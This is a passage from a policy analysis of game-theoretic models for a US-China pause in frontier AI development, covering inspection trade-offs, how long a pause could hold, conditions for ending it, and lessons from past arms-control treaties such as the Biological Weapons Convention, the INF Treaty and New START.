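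The formulas in the paper's appendix give two thresholds for a race between two equally capable countries, where the winner gains everything and there is little uncertainty about what it takes to win. Below a *C* of about 1.6, both race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, a joint pause and a joint race are both stable, and which one occurs depends on trust, as in the worked game when *p* is greater than 1/4. Above 8.9, each country would pause even if the other raced. If the loser kept 30 per cent of the prize, the first threshold would fall from 1.6 to about 0.8. Sharing the benefits of AI therefore makes a pause easier to reach, even if neither country becomes more afraid of AI.

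A gap between the countries makes agreement harder. If the leader has an 88 per cent chance of winning when both race, it will pause once *C* exceeds about 1.4, even if its rival keeps racing. The follower will keep racing until *C* reaches about 3.6, because a pause by the leader is its only chance to overtake. On these assumptions China, as the follower, would need a considerably greater fear of losing control than the United States would before it preferred to pause.

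Roussel and colleagues believe that governments are becoming more afraid. They cite open letters, American polls, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety and the safety institutes that several countries have founded. Most of this evidence is Western, and none of it shows what the Chinese leadership believes. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The paper's formulas are sound, but its claim that a moratorium may be closer than people assume rests on its weaker evidence about governments' fear.

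A frightening accident might not change minds either. In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Weisiger doubts that the Cold War's false alarms of nuclear attack made governments much more open to arms control.

### What inspectors learn

In the worked game, detecting cheating has no downside. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that in reality it does, and that this is usually what prevents states from limiting arms. They reason that fear of cheating cannot be the whole explanation, because a state could always let its rival inspect.

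In this model, one state may arm and another may monitor it. For a deal to hold, monitoring must catch secret arming often enough to deter it, but must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather break the deal and exploit what it has learned. If inspections revealed only whether the state was arming, some level of inspection would support a deal however strong the temptation to cheat. When inspections also reveal other secrets, the least inspection that would reassure one side may be more than the other can safely allow, and then no deal is possible.

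Iraq is their clearest case. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The United States was helping Saddam Hussein's opponents to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Saddam lived in palaces big enough to hide weapons work, and the office responsible for concealing the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. Inspectors could not investigate either without learning how to reach him. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, and the United States invaded in 2003.

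States avoid the problem if they can check each other's compliance from outside. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count in the dockyards. They did not limit aircraft, because any factory that built civilian planes could switch to bombers.

Limits on AI training look more like the second case, since checking what a data centre computes requires its owner's cooperation. It may also run military work and hold the parameters of the developer's best model. An inspector who copied those parameters would remove much of the advantage that the pause was supposed to preserve. Governments also want the chips for ordinary business. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe this dilemma in *Dual Use Deception*, where states want to restrict a technology's military uses without losing its civilian ones.

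Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be worse for a government that controls the press and hides the state of its economy and army, because inspectors might discover much more. That is a reason why an agreement with China would be harder than one with a democracy. But democracies also have secrets to protect. In the 1980s, American officials proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections of missile sites, then decided that they could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The two sides settled for inspections that included a sensor at a missile factory, which showed whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing technical details of the others. Amodo is developing devices for data centres that follow the same principle. Neutral inspectors might also help, if both governments trusted them and no spies infiltrated them.

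Fear of AI makes the trade-off easier. Suppose the most inspection China could safely allow would catch cheating 40 per cent of the time. In the worked game, that is too little at *p* = 0, where inspection must catch cheating more than half the time, but it is enough at *p* = 0.1.

### Bargaining between unequals

Equal payoffs of 3 for a joint pause are an optimistic assumption, because a pause would freeze whatever lead the United States has. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not agree to a pacing deal that leaves it in second place permanently. They conclude that Washington must be prepared to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal. This could mean restricting China's supply of AI chips or its trade more widely.

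Suppose a joint pause is worth 3.5 to the United States but only 1.5 to China, while a race is worth 2 to each. China would refuse to pause because it does better by racing. The United States could raise the pause's value to China by offering something in return, such as access to models. It could also make racing worse for China. If throttling cut China's payoff from racing to 1, China would sign.

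China would also be more tempted to cheat on a deal it accepted under threat. If there were no risk of catastrophe, cheating would leave it worse off only if the chance of detection were above five in six. That threshold would be three in four if a concession had instead raised China's share to 2.5, and one in two in the equal game. A deal made under threat therefore needs the closest inspection, but China would have little reason to welcome inspectors.

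China can also retaliate with restrictions of its own. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* notes that Chinese retaliation in the 2025 trade war made Trump back down. According to ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans*, China has reduced its dependence on the American market and has shown that it will withhold critical minerals and magnets. McFaul, in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, writes that a sharp break with the Chinese economy would cost more than $1 trillion in lost American sales over ten years. He adds that China depends on the world economy more than the United States depends on China, so pressure would work much better if Europe and Japan joined in.

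Withholding chips is the more credible threat, since China still relies on American chips, including smuggled ones. But the threat works only if China can end the restrictions by complying. Amodei wants to keep export controls whether or not China cooperates, so they would give Beijing no reason to sign.

Threats may also confirm suspicions that some in Beijing already have about arms control. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), an opinion column, describes a meeting in Beijing where its author mentioned American-Soviet coordination on nuclear weapons. His Chinese counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." Salib and Goldstein are right about second place, but the threat they recommend would probably work only alongside a concession that China could present at home as a gain.

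The United States may need a deal less than these payoffs imply. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if it could not follow American work closely. Chinese developers learn from the outputs of American models, copy proven methods, and benefit from leaks and theft, so they would have less to draw on if American companies slowed down. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on American compute would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it, and that longer safety testing before release might not shrink it at all. The payoff of 0 for pausing alone is therefore too pessimistic, at least for a modest slowdown. This reasoning does not extend to a long halt, because Chinese laboratories would continue their own research.

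*Safety Not Guaranteed*, another formal model, also finds that the follower shows some restraint. If the follower is weak or only moderately hostile, it does not use a risky technology until it has caught up with the leader.

### Stopping a rival by sabotage

A state might also stop its rival by force. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed that states rely on Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, modelled on nuclear deterrence. A government that saw a rival about to achieve dominance through AI would disable the project, first by covert cyberattack and then, if that failed, by striking data centres. Governments that expected this response would gain nothing from trying to achieve dominance.

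In the worked game, sabotage reduces the payoff from racing alone. If a successful attack cuts the racer's payoff to 1, racing alone is no longer worthwhile once the attack has more than a one-in-three chance of success, even without a risk of catastrophe. Sabotage doesn't require a treaty or the rival's consent to inspections, but it does require intelligence good enough to find the rival's project.

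Sabotage can be an alternative to an agreement or a reason to make one. In Coe and Vaynman's model, strikes, covert action and counter-arming are all costly things that states do when they have no deal, and both sides can gain from negotiating because a deal avoids those costs. Roussel and colleagues list the sabotage proposal among the mechanisms that could lead two countries to a joint moratorium. The treaty by Scher and colleagues combines an agreement with sabotage by allowing attacks on violators as a last resort.

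Advances in technology can make this kind of deterrence temporary, a point that Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, credits to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum. For example, a developer could spread training over many sites or put it underground. There is also no obvious threshold for an attack. A missile launch is unmistakable, but governments may disagree for months about whether a new model brings its developer close to dominance, and an attack based on a mistaken judgment could start a war.

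Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, worries that a very large American lead would make Beijing think it was running out of time to act. He cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that Chinese leaders who thought American companies were close to AGI might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a leader that alone knows whether it would use a decisive advantage to violate its rival's sovereignty. A rival that expects the worst has reason to attack early, even if the leader would never do this. Visible promises of restraint that require real sacrifice might therefore do more to keep the peace than a better ability to retaliate.

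### Where the numbers come from

All these results depend on payoffs that the modeller chooses. If racing alone were worth 2.9 in the worked game instead of 4, the prisoner's dilemma would disappear even without any danger or inspection. No model can establish which number is closer to how Washington or Beijing values racing alone. Where a joint pause and a joint race are both equilibria, the mathematics does not predict which one will happen. In Gan's model of a pause, for example, mutual racing remains possible even when an agreement could hold.

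The models also treat each country as a single player. Roussel and colleagues concede that an American governing party has to win elections, which can favour decisions that harm the country in the long run. But Vaynman argues in her 2026 book that uncertainty caused by a change of leaders or social unrest can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*.

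States in Roussel and colleagues' model also choose only once, whereas real governments could start with a small promise, watch what happens and then make a larger one. Roussel and colleagues expect that more players would probably leave less room for a pause, while doubt about who is ahead would leave more. States in the model cannot choose to continue with greater care, which is roughly what a pace limit would require. Roussel and colleagues suspect that this middle course would be rational only under very specific circumstances, but they have not modelled it.

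## Models of how long a pause can hold and how it ends

The payoffs in those games stay the same however long a pause lasts. In practice they would change even if nobody cheated, because factories would keep making chips that a country could use if it broke out of the pause. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has modelled how long two governments would keep to a voluntary pause under these conditions. He calls the countries only the leader and the follower, but he takes several of his numbers from the AI Futures Project's scenario for the United States and China.

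### How a follower catches up

The model measures AI capability on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0, AI can automate the engineering side of machine learning, and at 1 it surpasses human scientists in every field. A country's monthly progress follows this law:

progress = research productivity × √(compute used for research)

Because of the square root, a country needs four times the compute to progress twice as fast. Better models help with the research, so productivity rises with capability and is ten times as high at 1 as at 0. Compute doubles every six months. A leader that puts half its compute into this research gets from 0 to 1 in 18 months, and covers the second half of the scale in the last three months.

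The follower makes progress through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. Each month, diffusion closes 10.6 per cent of the remaining gap.

The follower starts six months behind but needs 12 months to catch a leader that halts. It takes longer because diffusion weakens as the gap closes, so the follower must close the rest of it mostly through its own research. If that research goes at a steady speed, the catch-up time is (1 + *u*) × ln(1 + *u*) / *u* times the original lead, where *u* is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader stops. When *u* is 4, the catch-up time is about twice the lead.

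Gan calculated that for the AI Futures Project's six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time both to be true, diffusion must supply 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress. Nobody has measured this share. A simpler version of the calculation gives 94 per cent for a four-month lag and 58 per cent for an eight-month lag.

These numbers also imply that the follower's own research achieves only what the leader could do with 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute. That seems too low for China, which has several developers near the frontier. A follower that started six months behind but had as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, even without diffusion.

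In the main example, a leader that pauses alone has a year before the follower overtakes it. In the model, a badly designed pace limit in one country could also be worse than none. If both countries race, the probability of catastrophe (a disastrous failure or a loss of control over AI) is 80 per cent. A ceiling on monthly risk in the leading country reduces the danger from its own AI but raises the total probability to 97 per cent. This is because the ceiling slows the leader mainly near the end, when AI models are most dangerous, and the follower, which has no ceiling, catches up. If the leader instead kept research at 5 per cent of its compute throughout and used 25 per cent for safety, the total would fall to 41 per cent.

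### Why the response window shrinks

In a joint pause, both countries stop capabilities research but continue safety research. A year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the danger from every later model by nearly two-thirds. The capability gap between the countries stays the same, so neither loses its position by complying.

The leader is at risk if the follower secretly resumes work and reaches the level at which the leader paused. The leader's response window is therefore the follower's catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its own work. This window shrinks during the pause because compute keeps growing. A secret project that begins in month 24 starts from the same capability as one that begins in month 0, but does its own research four times as fast. Diffusion is no faster, so the window falls only by about half, from 12 months to 5.7.

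An inspection standard that is good enough at the start can therefore fail later. If the follower cheats in month 12 and inspectors take ten months to discover it, they are more than a month too late.

Gan then asks how much inspection would deter a breakout and whether both governments would pay for it. A joint pause is worth 2.5 to each country before inspection costs. A country that breaks out gets 3.2 if the other doesn't respond in time, and a country that waits while its rival advances gets 0.6. If inspectors catch a cheater within the response window, the other country resumes development and both get 1, the payoff from a race.

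To deter cheating, the chance of catching it in time must be at least 32 per cent, because 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5. A shorter window requires more intensive inspection to maintain that chance. Gan measures intensity as the average number of times a month that inspectors would uncover a continuing secret project. The required intensity is 0.383 divided by the window in months.

Inspection lowers each country's payoff by 27 times its intensity. A pause gives each country a payoff 1.5 higher than a race does, so neither will accept an intensity above 1.5/27, or 0.056. At that intensity, inspectors can deter cheating only if the window is at least 6.9 months. The follower's window shrinks to that length in month 18.9. More intense inspection could still deter cheating after that, but both governments would prefer a race to that much inspection.

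| Month of the pause | Response window in months | Inspection needed (findings a month) | Value of the pause after inspection costs (a race is worth 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

A 32 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter only governments that calculate as the model assumes. If a government cheated anyway, it would have a 68 per cent chance of going undetected. A government that wanted protection from a reckless rival would need much more inspection than the table shows.

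The date also depends heavily on the assumptions. In each row of the next table, Gan changes one assumption for a planned 36-month pause.

| Change to the main example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Inspection costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspection costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
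| The follower does as much safety research as the leader, and inspectors confirm it | 25.5 |
| The leader expects 55 per cent of control after a race, not half | 10.8 |
| The follower has equal compute but is six months behind | Never |
| The countries are equal in compute and capability, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

If inspection costs half as much, the pause does not break down in month 31.8, because too little of the 36 months remains for a secret project to overtake the leader before the planned restart. Halving the cost would also allow a pause with the follower that has equal compute, at least at first.

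Matched safety research makes the pause more valuable by lowering the risk under the agreement, so each government gains less from cheating and will pay more for inspection. Negotiators might find this the easiest improvement to accept, because neither side has to give up any capability. The estimate of its effect on the date is illustrative, since Gan applies a reduction in risk from one part of the model to a number he chose in another.

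### What the dates depend on

The scenario assumes a 75 per cent probability of catastrophe if the leader develops AI at full speed. Gan takes this figure from the AI Futures Project, and it is a judgement. He also writes that no evidence guides the values he assigns to survival and control over AI, which he uses to calculate the payoffs. He calls the resulting dates conditional boundaries, and they are not estimates of how long a treaty would last.

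The main example also uses lower risks than the rest of the scenario. It gives catastrophe a probability of 10 per cent in a joint pause, 20 per cent if one country advances and 40 per cent in a race. With the scenario's figures, 2.3 per cent for a full joint pause and 80 per cent for a race, the pause can hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, racing is so dangerous that if the follower broke out of the pause, the leader would rather wait than race in response. The follower can foresee this, so no amount of inspection deters it from breaking out. If full-speed development carries a 25 per cent risk, each country gains less from the pause, and at the original inspection cost neither will pay for inspections beyond the first few days.

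Fear weakens the threat to resume racing, which is the only punishment in Gan's model. This complicates the earlier result that frightened governments need less verification. An agreement between very frightened governments would need other penalties, such as sanctions or a loss of access to chips.

The inspection cost in Gan's model covers only resources, not the danger that inspectors will learn military or commercial secrets. Coe and Vaynman consider that danger the main obstacle to arms control. If it limits how much inspection China or the United States will allow, the pause would fail sooner than the model predicts, and making inspections cheaper would not prevent that.

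Other assumptions make the model too pessimistic. It assumes that the follower's secret project is as large as its normal research programme, which would be very hard to hide once inspectors had registered its chips. A hidden project with 4 per cent of that compute would do its own research at a fifth of the speed, giving the other side longer to respond. The model also treats being overtaken as a loss. But if the follower broke out on the first day and the leader waited the full 36 months, the leader would still reach the top of the scale first. Being overtaken would therefore be a loss only if the follower gained an advantage it could use during its temporary lead.

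The direction of Gan's main result is more reliable than any of the dates. If chips accumulate during a pause, a breakout becomes faster and inspectors have less time to find it. If compute did not grow at all, the window in his model would not shrink. This is a good reason for the Executive Council in the treaty by Scher and colleagues to use its power to cap chip production from the first day.

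Plan A's pause is meant to last five years, more than three times as long as the 18.9 months in the main example. Extending Gan's equations to month 60 leaves a response window of about one month. With the same payoffs, inspection would have to cost less than a sixth of what he assumes. Plan A puts the supply of new chips under joint control, so the two governments could slow the growth of that supply. But it also makes research more transparent, which would probably increase diffusion to the follower. Halving diffusion lengthens the initial catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months, and faster diffusion would shorten it.

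A series of shorter pauses, each with a review and a stricter inspection standard than the last, fits the model better than a single five-year commitment. Gan does not model renewals, but he notes that governments may find it easier to cooperate if they expect to deal with each other again.

### How a pause might end

A pause lowers risk only if something has changed by the time development resumes. In Gan's model, a joint pause of 24 months reduces the probability of catastrophe from 80 to 7 per cent, but this assumes the first country to finish ends the danger from the other's AI. If the other country also finishes development, the same pause reduces the probability only from 99 to 79 per cent.

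Restarting is also dangerous, because developers could suddenly use all the chips they had accumulated. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* argues that people would foresee this jump in capability and might keep extending the pause to avoid it. Each extension would make the eventual jump larger. This is another reason to limit the growth of compute as well as its use.

A pause could also be weakened from the start if governments expect it never to end. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* reports an informal online conversation with antra, a contributor at the research group Anima Labs, who thinks politics would make it virtually impossible to resume development and that governments can foresee this. A government that eventually wants advanced AI would then have a reason to cheat early, though a credible way to end the pause would make this less tempting. Antra also guesses,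 without a calculation, that limits on training could last three or four years at most before someone defected.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines such an exit. Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China have capped the compute in any training run and would raise the cap in stages once they had met some condition. This cap is less strict than the halt in Gan's model because AI models could still improve through better data and methods.

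Earlier treaties offer little guidance on how to end a pause. Finke surveys treaties on subjects from nuclear arms to the ozone layer, and none of them lists achievements that would end the treaty. Their termination clauses mostly cover expiry, renewal and early withdrawal. New START, for example, had a fixed term, was extended once, and has now expired.

Finke rates the possible conditions on four qualities, giving the most weight to accuracy, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. An accurate condition is one that developers meet only when the danger has really fallen. Sovereignty is how much freedom a condition leaves each state to act on its own judgement. A verifiable condition leaves no doubt about whether developers have met it. Precedent is whether similar conditions have worked in past treaties.

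| Condition for raising or ending the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None in the treaty | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed term | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
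| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that the parties specify later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

The end of a fixed term is easy to verify, but the date doesn't depend on whether it is safe to resume. Developers who expect the limit to lapse can spend the last year preparing to speed up development as soon as it does.

An absence of incidents is a weak test for lifting the limit because it covers only models already in use. A country could go five years without an incident from those models and still be unable to control a much more capable system. Anyone who wanted to keep the limit could also cause an incident on purpose. Finke's high rating for verifiability seems generous, since he notes that it may be unclear whether the AI or its user caused the harm.

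A joint global project would reduce the pressure to race, and governments could easily see whether it existed. But it would need a level of cooperation that may be unprecedented, and it might become powerful compared with any single member. If the treaty required a particular country to take part, that country could prolong the limit by staying out.

Safety criteria match the purpose of the agreement most closely, but nobody has written a satisfactory set. Finke suggests a council of experts, who might judge the overall danger or decide whether researchers have solved specific problems, such as making a model withstand attempts to draw harmful output from it. In one trial he describes, testers spent 3,000 hours on a system and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened a challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that relied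 on the first result would have relaxed the limit too soon.

Finke recommends a five-year agreement that sets up a new organisation at the start. The organisation would spend the five years proposing conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption, which the parties would have to accept. If they could not agree by the end, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. This is a sensible compromise, since researchers may know much more about AI safety by then, but it postpones the hardest negotiation to a time when the parties may have large stocks of unused chips.

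A party could leave earlier with four months' notice if extraordinary events justified it. Finke has in mind a holdout that obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit. He chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken about that long. In Gan's main example, a follower that secretly resumed work on the day it gave notice would still be behind four months later, at least during the first two years of a pause. But the follower with equal compute could overtake the leader within four months if it gave notice a year into the pause.

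### Dean Ball's questions

Marginal Revolution's *A bilateral AI pause?* reprints five questions that the American policy writer Dean Ball put to pause supporters in March 2026. According to Persuasion, Ball was the main staff drafter of America's AI Action Plan, so he knows how the US government handles AI policy. The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* reports that he has since announced he is joining OpenAI to build a team on frontier AI policy, which gives him a professional interest in the answers.

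Ball first asks what the United States and China would have to achieve before ending a pause, who would decide that they had achieved it, and what would happen if they disagreed. Supporters of a pause have not agreed on a measure for when to end one. Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball* is a debate on a ban that would last until there was scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, argued for the ban and Ball against it. Those conditions leave open which scientists count and how anyone would establish public support in China.

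Ball's question about disagreement has a better answer, because a treaty can specify what happens when the parties fail to agree. Under the consensus rule in Scher and colleagues' draft, the more cautious government prevails. Finke's agreement ends unless the parties extend it, so the government that wants to resume development prevails. The consensus rule protects better against an early restart, but a government that fears being trapped in the pause may refuse to sign. A fixed first term with a limited number of extensions might be acceptable to both sides, although the pause would sometimes end before the safety work was finished.

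Ball next asks whether a bilateral pause would need capital controls to stop Americans from funding chip factories, data centres and AI laboratories in other countries, and whether the United States would have to revoke researchers' passports to stop them from taking their work abroad. Chip controls could achieve much of what capital controls would, because a data centre built abroad still needs chips. Scher and colleagues' presumption against selling new chips to non-members takes this approach, but it would not affect chips already abroad, and it would weaken if other countries learned to make advanced chips themselves.

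Researchers are harder to control, because they carry their knowledge with them. If diffusion matters as much as Gan assumes, a few experienced people could help a holdout more than a large investment would. Scher and colleagues propose tracking former AI researchers, which is much less drastic than taking away their passports but would only reveal that someone had left. Offers of well-paid safety research at home might persuade many of them to stay, though probably not all.

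Ball points out that capital controls and restrictions on leaving the country are common in autocracies. This is a serious objection to a long pause between two countries. China could impose such controls with less domestic resistance than the United States would face. Licensing chips and inspecting large data centres would intrude on far fewer people, and a shorter pause might need little else.

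He ends by asking whether the agreement should therefore include every country able to host large data centres. The campaign group PauseAI already says that a long pause has to be global. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that some governments might be reckless enough to carry on, and says the others would need to monitor them and enforce the ban.

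The number of countries that must join a pause depends partly on how long it is meant to last. If another developer would need a couple of years to reach the frontier, as Scher and colleagues estimate, a pause of 12 or 18 months could begin with only two countries. A five-year pause would need the other countries that could host frontier AI development to join, or a way to keep chips from those that refused.

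## Past arms control with authoritarian states

A pause can last only if the governments that sign it comply. The Soviet Union, Russia and China have all signed arms control treaties, and their compliance has varied with what each treaty required and how well others could verify it.

Much of the public evidence about violations comes from the U.S. government, which has an interest in the result, so a finding that nobody else has confirmed is one party's accusation. The U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) finds that the United States kept all its obligations and that several of its rivals broke theirs. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department’s Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* criticised an earlier edition for offering little evidence.

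### Warnings about missile launches

Agreements to give warning of military activity have lasted longer than agreements to limit weapons. Under agreements from 1988 and 1989, Washington and Moscow tell each other in advance about launches of long-range missiles and major bomber exercises. In 2023 the United States stopped sending the notifications required by New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, because Russia had suspended its own participation. According to the State Department, the United States continued to send the launch warnings. Neither side gains by staying silent, because each wants the other to know that a missile launch is only a test.

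A communication channel also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

### The biological ban, without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans states from developing, making or keeping biological weapons and requires them to destroy any they have, but it does not provide for inspections. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, explains that the great powers accepted this partly because they thought secret violations were unlikely to threaten their security seriously. President Nixon reportedly saw little use for biological weapons as a deterrent because he could answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons. Effective inspections would also have required access to civilian biotechnology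 companies, which might have exposed trade secrets.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and a year later expanded its weapons work through Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. Biopreparat employed about 50,000 people at 52 sites, according to The National Interest's *In 1979, the Soviet Union Covered Up a Bio 'Chernobyl'*.

In April 1979, maintenance workers at a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk failed to replace a filter, and anthrax spores escaped, killing at least 68 people. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified American documents, the news got out that October when a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt printed a short report. American analysts then re-examined satellite images and intercepted signals from the spring and found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the plant. The Soviet government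 blamed tainted meat and kept foreign investigators out of the city.

Even with this evidence, experts disagreed for more than a decade. The CIA consulted Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, who doubted the American explanation and told a Senate hearing in 1989 that the evidence supported the Soviet one. The decisive information came from insiders. The director of a Biopreparat institute defected in 1989, and the organisation's former deputy director followed in 1992. In February 1992 the new Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the violation to President Bush. Meselson was then able to visit the city, where his team found that nearly all the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

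The Soviet Union continued the programme after the accident, building a replacement plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan with an estimated capacity of 300 tons of anthrax spores in 220 days. Yeltsin banned the work in 1992, but the State Department believes that Russia still has an offensive programme. NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* notes that Russia denies this. The State Department also believes that China, which joined the convention in 1984, had a programme until at least the late 1980s. China has submitted the convention's voluntary reports every year since 1989 but has never mentioned such a programme in them.

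This history is discouraging for a ban on AI help with biological weapons. The Soviet Union concealed the scale of a programme with tens of thousands of staff for more than fifteen years, and a government that used AI to design pathogens in its own laboratories would have far less to hide. However, governments may again accept a ban they cannot fully check, because the great powers' original reasoning still applies. A secret violation would be dangerous but would probably not decide which country was stronger.

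Sverdlovsk also shows how the AI incident channel could fail. An honest report of the accident would have exposed a banned programme, so Soviet officials had a strong reason to lie. The channel should work better for accidents in lawful civilian work. During a halt, it might fail when it was most needed, because the party that lost control of a system might have been training it illegally.

### The chemical ban, with inspectors

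According to Harack and colleagues, governments took decades to agree on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, because they would not sign until they had worked out how to verify compliance. Members declare their chemical weapons, and international inspectors watch them being destroyed. Private chemical plants above certain thresholds must also file declarations and admit inspectors. The convention is a useful model for AI development rules because it covers an ordinary industry whose products have military uses.

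The United States destroyed the last of its declared chemical weapons in July 2023. Russia had announced in 2017 that it had finished destroying its own, but the following year a Russian nerve agent poisoned a former spy in Salisbury, England. A country can destroy thousands of tonnes under supervision and still keep a few grams, or the knowledge of how to make more.

Syria reluctantly gave up a large chemical arsenal, but inspectors could not confirm that it had declared everything. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. Bashar al-Assad's government declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which foreign ships had removed by mid-2014. Inspectors repeatedly found gaps in the declaration, and in April 2017 sarin killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. Investigators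 from the United Nations and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons held the government responsible.

The penalties were uneven. The United States fired missiles at the air base from which the attack had come, and in 2021 the convention's members suspended Syria's voting rights. But Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed an extension of the joint investigation. The convention removed most of the arsenal, but inspectors had a government willing to help them find the rest only after Assad fell in December 2024.

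Inspectors can confirm what a state declares far more easily than they can prove that it has nothing else. Harack and colleagues suggest that hidden activity is easier to rule out when it depends on a finite resource such as computing power, because every chip that inspectors account for leaves fewer for secret work. Inspectors looking for sarin had no comparable total to check against. If China and the United States could trace nearly all their AI chips, a halt might be easier to verify than the chemical weapons ban.

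### Limits on tests, missiles and warheads

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 is a close precedent for a cap on the size of training runs. It let the United States and the Soviet Union keep testing nuclear weapons underground but limited each explosion to 150 kilotons. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of probably exceeding the limit. American experts had estimated the size of the explosions from seismic waves, which pass more easily through the rock under the main Soviet test site than through the rock in Nevada, so a Soviet explosion produced a stronger signal than an American one of the same size. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded in 1988 that the Soviet tests were consistent with the limit. Later that year the two countries measured explosions together at each other's sites, and the treaty entered into force in 1990.

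A government could make the same mistake with AI if it estimates another's training runs from electricity use or satellite images. The parties could avoid some false accusations by testing their methods together on a few known training runs before the limit took effect.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles by 1991, and each kept inspectors at a missile factory in the other country until 2001.

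Russia broke the treaty after those inspections ended. According to American intelligence, it tested a new cruise missile over a long distance from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. It then tested the same missile from a mobile launcher over less than 500 kilometres. Each test could appear legal, but together they let Russia develop a forbidden weapon. An AI developer might similarly split a forbidden training run into several permitted ones. The United States publicly accused Russia of the violation in 2014, which Russia denied, and left the treaty in 2019.

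New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Both had met the limits by 2018, though Russia complained that the United States had improperly excluded 56 submarine missile launchers and 41 bombers by declaring them converted, according to *The New START Treaty* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state media outlet. Governments limiting AI could have a similar dispute over chips that one of them claims to have retired.

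Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. He argued that Russia could not admit American inspectors to its nuclear sites while the United States and its allies sought its defeat in Ukraine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). The United States responded by withholding its own data and revoking Russian inspectors' visas, but it stayed within the treaty's limits. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports that both governments said they were still observing those limits.

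The inspections therefore ended nearly six years before the limits expired, and the war in Ukraine removed any chance of reviving them. A crisis over Taiwan could also end inspections of data centres. Losing inspections would be much more dangerous during an AI halt than it was under New START. Neither the United States nor Russia could build enough missiles in a few months to change the balance between them, but in Gan's model of a pause, a few months without inspection could be enough for a breakout to succeed.

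New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep to its limits for another year if the United States did the same, but Trump wanted a new treaty that included China. Lewis and Stein's *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026) mentions reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. A senior American official then said he knew of no informal agreement to keep the limits, according to the Libertarian Institute's *US Official Says No ‘Gentlemen’s Agreement’ with Russia* (2026). In August the Russian newspaper Kommersant cited a source as saying that the two governments were holding no talks on the subject.

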